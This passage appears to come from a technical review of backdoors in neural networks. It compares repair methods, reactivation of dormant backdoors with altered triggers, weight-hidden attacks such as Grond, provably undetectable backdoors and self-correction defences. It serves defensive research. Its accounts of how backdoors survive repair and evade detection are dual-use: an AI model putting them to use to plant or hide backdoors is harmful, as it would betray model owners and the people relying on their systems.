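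The result depends on the step length $\rho$. For the blended-noise trigger, ASR after further training was 33.3% with $\rho = 0.1$, 10.1% with 0.3 and 2.7% with 0.5, and the larger steps lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but an owner who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose $\rho$ this way. They suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%, which can be applied without the trigger. The method also depends on reconstructing the trigger reasonably well, and reconstruction has failed on some triggers that cover the whole image.

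### Dormant backdoors and altered triggers

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for remains of the backdoor in the activations instead of the weights. They selected the neurons that react most to the trigger in the backdoored model. Then they measured how similar the activations of these neurons on triggered images were in the repaired model. Their backdoor existence coefficient puts this similarity on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1:

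$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_l^{\text{repaired}} - S_l^{\text{clean}}}{1 - S_l^{\text{clean}}}.$$

$S_l$ is the similarity to the backdoored model in layer $l$, and $N$ is the number of layers. If the similarity in one layer is 0.8 for the repaired model and 0.3 for the clean one, that layer's score is $(0.8-0.3)/(1-0.3) = 0.71$.

For the three attacks and three repairs they plotted, the coefficient stayed high even where the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. They conclude that the backdoors remain in the models but are dormant.

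Part of the high score may be unrelated to the backdoor. A repaired model keeps most of the backdoored model's weights, so many of its neurons still serve the same functions. A clean model trained separately differs from both in ways unrelated to the trigger, so even a repair that removed the backdoor perfectly could score well above zero. A model repaired with the real trigger would be a better comparison, because it also starts from the backdoored model and, in Min and colleagues' tests, behaved almost like a clean model.

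Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that small changes to the original trigger could reactivate backdoors in repaired models, without any change to the models. Their experiments covered nine attacks and eight defences, and included both ordinary classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The researchers report that reactivation worked even when the attacker could only send inputs to the model and see its scores.

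Adversarial examples fool models that never had a backdoor, so a successful attack of this kind doesn't prove that a backdoor survived the repair. In Min and colleagues' version of the attack, small changes to triggered CIFAR-10 images raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 points on average. The same changes had little effect on clean models or on images without the trigger, which suggests that part of the backdoor remained. But an earlier form of their attack did fool clean models, and they had to add a loss term to prevent this. Their result shows that some changes work only on models that once had a backdoor, but not that every successful change depends on one.

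The attack works better when the attacker knows which repair the owner used. When Min and colleagues prepared the changes for one repair and tried them on models repaired in other ways, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 32%. This is much lower than when the repairs matched, but still a serious failure if the owner believes the backdoor is gone.

### Hiding the backdoor in the weights

An attacker can also prepare for repair when planting the backdoor. Abad and colleagues say a backdoor can leave traces in the image, the activations or the weights. The warp is hard to see in the image but leaves clear traces in the activations, while Adap-Blend has a visible pattern but inconspicuous activations. Abad and colleagues describe a newer attack, Grond, as well hidden in all three. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduced Grond, and its developers also worked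 on the review.

Grond is most obviously a problem for repairs that look for unusual weights. Channel-Lipschitz pruning, for example, has nothing to delete if planting the backdoor creates no channels with unusual weights. Abad and colleagues did not test Grond, so their results can't show how far each repair falls short against it. Only nine of the 183 papers they reviewed reported how well hidden the tested attacks were.

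MEDIC and UNIT rely on how neurons respond to clean inputs rather than on finding suspicious weights, so hiding a backdoor only in the weights should make little difference to them. Hiding it in the activations is more likely to matter, at least for UNIT, which was much less effective against Adap-Blend than against the warp. An attack that hides the backdoor in both, such as Grond, might be harder still to remove, but Grond appeared after UNIT and was not among the 14 attacks UNIT was tested on.

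### What this implies for clones and caps

Min and colleagues did not test MEDIC or UNIT, so the following is inference from how the two methods work.

A MEDIC clone starts from random weights. If backdoors return because a repaired model stays close to the backdoored one, cloning should have an advantage over fine-tuning and pruning. The closest evidence is Lee and colleagues' experiment on language models, in which only the student that started with the old weights relearned Korean quickly.

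The advantage isn't guaranteed, because the cloning loss can pull the new network back towards the backdoored weights. A clone trained with a high temperature and a small cloning term would probably resist further training better than one that follows the original closely, but would also tend to be less accurate. Where MEDIC leaves part of the backdoor active, as it does for the Clean Label attack, there is no reason to expect the clone to behave like a clean model.

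Researchers could check this with the test Min and colleagues used, by training a clone on the same 1,000 images, five of them with the BadNets trigger, and comparing its attack success rate with that of a clean model. Mixing the clone's weights with the original's would show whether the clone has moved away from the backdoored model or returned to it.

UNIT caps the network's activations but keeps all the original weights, so removing the caps restores the backdoor in full. This could happen by accident if someone copies the weights into a standard version of the network, for instance to convert the model for a phone. An owner who uses UNIT has to check that the caps are still there after every conversion.

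Further training with the caps in place is a different matter. In the earlier example of a single neuron, a cap of 1.6 lets the trigger raise the activation by only 0.6. To restore the original extra input of 2.5 to the next neuron through this neuron alone, training would have to raise the connecting weight from 0.5 to

$$\frac{2.5}{0.6} \approx 4.2,$$

more than eight times its old value. That would also magnify the neuron's response to clean images and probably damage accuracy. Caps might therefore slow the return of a backdoor that depends on a few very active neurons.

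Activation caps would offer less protection if training can spread the backdoor's effect over many neurons, each of which stays below its cap. Wang and colleagues' attack on MMAC showed that a backdoor can work with caps in place, although their attacker trained the model from the start to achieve this. An altered trigger could also get past the caps without any training, because the old connections between the trigger and the target class are all still in the network. The attacker would only need to find a version of the trigger that uses them at ordinary activation levels.

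## Repair that comes with a proof

Almost all the evidence so far comes from experiments with triggers the researchers already knew. A proof could also cover triggers nobody has tried, but MEDIC's theorem on removal covers only one family of backdoors in a two-feature classifier. Cryptographers and learning theorists have proved much broader guarantees for some simple tasks. Their methods don't look for the backdoor, because in some models no practical test can find it.

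### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it work out how to change any application slightly so that the model approves it. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can plant this backdoor without the bank being able to detect it.

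"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a test $T$ examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has

$$\big|\Pr[T(\text{backdoored model})=1]-\Pr[T(\text{clean model})=1]\big|\approx 0.$$

The test then flags clean models about as often as backdoored ones, so its result is useless. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A much slower test might succeed, but an efficient test that succeeded would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

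If the bank can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs, an attacker can hide such a backdoor in any model. If the bank also has the weights and training data, as owners often do, the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). According to the same paper, a later extension to arbitrary networks relies on cryptographic tools that are still impractical.

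*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for some deep networks: even a test with unlimited computing time cannot reliably tell the backdoored models from honest ones. The proof requires that the first layer be random and stay fixed during training, and that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. It also concerns a different kind of backdoor, which lets the attacker find very different inputs that get almost the same output. Honest networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently without the attacker's secret.

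An undetectable backdoor may still be removable, though not necessarily by fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some of their backdoors survive further training by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights. They suggest that the company training the model could prove it had followed an agreed procedure, including how it chose random numbers. This would suit a bank that only rents computing power, but not one that relies on the company to design the training.

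### Correcting an answer without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* uses self-correction, an idea from the 1980s. To find the answer for a given input, the owner runs the model on random inputs and works out the answer from those outputs, never relying on the model's output for the given input.

The simplest case is a linear function over bits. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the true label is 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner knows that the labels follow a rule of this type, but not which bits count. To add two strings, add them bit by bit, with $1+1=0$. If $h$ is the true rule, then for any strings $x$ and $r$

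$$h(x+r)+h(r)=h(x),$$

because $r$ contributes twice and cancels out.

Suppose the first, fourth and seventh of eight bits count.

| String | Bits that count | True label |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ = 10110010 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| $r$ = 01100111 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $x+r$ = 11010101 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

If $x$ contains the trigger, the backdoored model may answer 0 instead of 1. The owner ignores that answer, queries the model on $r$ and $x+r$, and adds the results to get the correct answer, $1+0=1$.

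The model can also be wrong about $r$ or $x+r$. Suppose it is wrong on at most 1% of all strings. The owner picks $r$ at random, so the model is wrong about it at most 1% of the time. The same holds for $x+r$, which is just as random because each possible string results from exactly one choice of $r$. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is therefore at most 2%. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove this bound for every $x$, including one the attacker has chosen.

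The owner can reduce the error further by repeating the process with new random strings and taking a majority vote:

| Pairs of queries | Chance of a wrong final answer, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.008% |
| 11 | 0.000003% |

The trigger in $x$ no longer matters because the model never receives $x$. Suppose the trigger is a certain pattern in ten particular bits of a longer string. A random string has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing that pattern, and so does $x+r$, whether or not $x$ contains it. To defeat the vote, the attacker would have to make at least half the pairs give the wrong result, so the model would have to be wrong on at least 25% of all strings, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

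Randomised smoothing, which Goldwasser and colleagues considered in 2022, also combines answers to several random inputs, but it generates those inputs by adding noise to $x$. It works if the owner knows how far the trigger can move an input and adds enough noise to compensate. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the model wrong on every input near $x$ while barely affecting overall accuracy. Self-correction can query inputs anywhere, so corrupting the area around $x$ is not enough to defeat it.

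### What the owner has to assume

The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker planted the backdoor. It requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the owner can check with random clean examples, and the true labels to follow a known type of rule. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* treats the second condition as its only security assumption, since the attacker controls the model but not the true labels.

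The paper calls a repair secure if its results are nearly the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplied. The repaired answers must match those of a reference model that doesn't depend on the suspect model. They can still be wrong where the reference model is wrong, but the attacker has almost no influence over where those errors occur.

An owner who knows the type of rule might learn it from clean examples alone. This is easy for the rule in the bit example if every label is correct. If some labels are wrong at random, cryptographers believe that learning the rule is infeasible for long strings, but it becomes easy for someone who can choose which strings to have labelled. The owner can do this by querying the suspect model, so the model is useful even though the owner doesn't trust it.

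### Repairing a whole model or a single answer

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives methods for repairing a whole model and for repairing a single answer. Repairing the whole model produces a new one that the owner can use for any input. Repairing a single answer usually takes less work, but the owner has to query the model again for each new input.

The whole-model method works on random strings of $n$ bits. With labels written as $+1$ and $-1$, any rule for such strings is a weighted sum of the odd-or-even functions from the example. The method requires every weight in the true rule to be zero or at least some value $\tau$ in size. The owner queries the suspect model to find which functions have large weights, then estimates those weights from clean examples. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the list of functions is the same whatever backdoor it contains, and the attacker can't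 influence the clean examples.

This covers small decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. For trees with up to about $\log_2 n$ questions in a row, the repair takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such rules from random examples alone. But the suspect model's error rate must be at most $(\tau/12)^2$. With 128 bits and seven questions, $\tau$ is $1/64$, so the model must be wrong on fewer than two strings in a million. Confirming that would take more than a million clean examples. The constant 12 may be stricter than necessary, but according to the paper, this technique seems to need an error below about $\tau^2$ in any case.

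The single-answer method works when the labels are numbers, such as prices, and are nearly a linear function of $n$ numerical features. The inputs must be spread evenly over a convex region, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The owner picks two random points on a straight line with $x$, because subtracting a random point from $x$, as in the bit example, could give a point outside the region. Each of the two points, taken alone, must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the region. The owner draws a line through the model's answers at these points, reads off the value at $x$, repeats this several times and takes the median.

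This needs clean examples only to check accuracy, and the number of queries doesn't grow with $n$. Learning the rule from scratch would take at least about $n$ examples. But errors grow roughly in proportion to $n$. In a 100-dimensional ball, almost all the volume is close to the surface. If $x$ is at the centre, the two random points are typically only about 1% of the radius apart, so following the line back to $x$ magnifies any error about a hundredfold. To guarantee a house price within \$1,000 from 100 features, the proof requires a model that is within 50 cents of the true price on nearly all houses.

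The attacker can still choose the answer within that \$1,000 margin. A refined version uses clean examples to estimate the attacker's influence and subtract it, so the answers are right on average. This requires the noise in the true labels to be harmless.

| Repair | Rule behind the true labels | Clean examples for the repair | Queries to the suspect model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Weighted sum with no small weights | More as $\tau$ gets smaller | Polynomial in $n$ and $1/\tau$ | Very accurate suspect model needed |
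| One answer, linear | Nearly linear | None | Independent of $n$ | Error grows about $n$-fold |
| One answer, polynomial of degree $d$ | Nearly polynomial | None | Proportional to $d$ | Error grows by up to about $(nd^2)^d$ |

### Recognising a triggered input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise a triggered input when it arrives. In their setting, the trigger is a single random input. The attacker then changes the model's answer to that input, and may change its answers to at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.

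Their defence resembles distillation. The defender trains new models on small random samples of the suspect model's answers and has them vote on the new input. If most disagree with the suspect model, the defender rejects the input. The samples must be small so that they usually miss the altered answers. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 inputs contains an altered answer at most about one time in five.

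The samples must also be large enough to learn from. Christiano and colleagues measure this with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a type of model can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing time, the defence is reliable only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by this number. Large neural networks can fit arbitrary labels on a huge number of inputs, so the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that change very few answers.

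They also prove that any type of model that can be learned efficiently can be defended efficiently. When the inputs are random bits, small decision trees are even easier to defend, because the defender only has to check whether an input leads to an unusually long series of questions. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can recognise triggered inputs for all circuits of reasonable size.

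### Why the proofs don't cover photographs or text

Self-correction needs a rule that connects the label of one input to the labels of random others, and nobody knows such a rule for photographs. To decide whether a picture shows a stop sign, the owner would have to combine the model's answers about other pictures, each of which looks like an ordinary street scene chosen at random. Adding random pixel values would only produce noise, and accuracy on photographs doesn't show how the model handles noise. Random strings of words cause the same problem for a language model.

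*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* also proves that if the labels follow no pattern, querying the suspect model saves almost nothing compared with learning from clean examples. Photographs and text have patterns, but it is an open question whether any of them suit this kind of repair. The proof covers only methods that query the model, so a method that also uses the weights might do better.

### Hiding a backdoor in a modern network

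Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, adapted the idea of undetectable backdoors to ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Their attack strengthens a distinction the network has already learned between two classes. They conjecture that an owner without clean models for comparison cannot detect the backdoor in practice. Proving this would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has.

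They tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes, using CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. Each of the repairs below could lower clean accuracy by up to 5%. The table shows averages of their published results.

| Model | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Clean model, given the same triggered images | 53% |
| Backdoored model, no repair | 93% |
| After pruning | 88% |
| After limiting the size of the weights | 82% |
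| After adding noise to the weights | 83% |

Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor in any of the 16 cases. Eggen and colleagues also report that the attack success rate stayed high after five epochs of fine-tuning, with or without pruning first. They accept that enough fine-tuning would remove the backdoor, because it eventually amounts to retraining the network.

The triggers are computed to push an image towards the target class, so they often work as ordinary adversarial examples, and even the clean models have an attack success rate (ASR) of 53%. A perfect repair might therefore still leave an ASR of around 50%. In one case, limiting the weights reduced the ASR from 88% to 35%, close to the clean model's 27%.

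The backdoor was sometimes visible in ordinary tests. It lowered the vision transformer's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. ResNet-18 lost about 4 points on average and 9 in the worst case, which a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice.

Eggen and colleagues did not test MEDIC or UNIT. Their limit applies to weights, whereas UNIT caps activations. Caps might not help much if the trigger mostly produces activations the model also needs to recognise clean images of the target class. A MEDIC clone would start without the strengthened distinction, but it would still have to learn to tell the two classes apart, so the trigger might fool it about as often as it fools a clean model.
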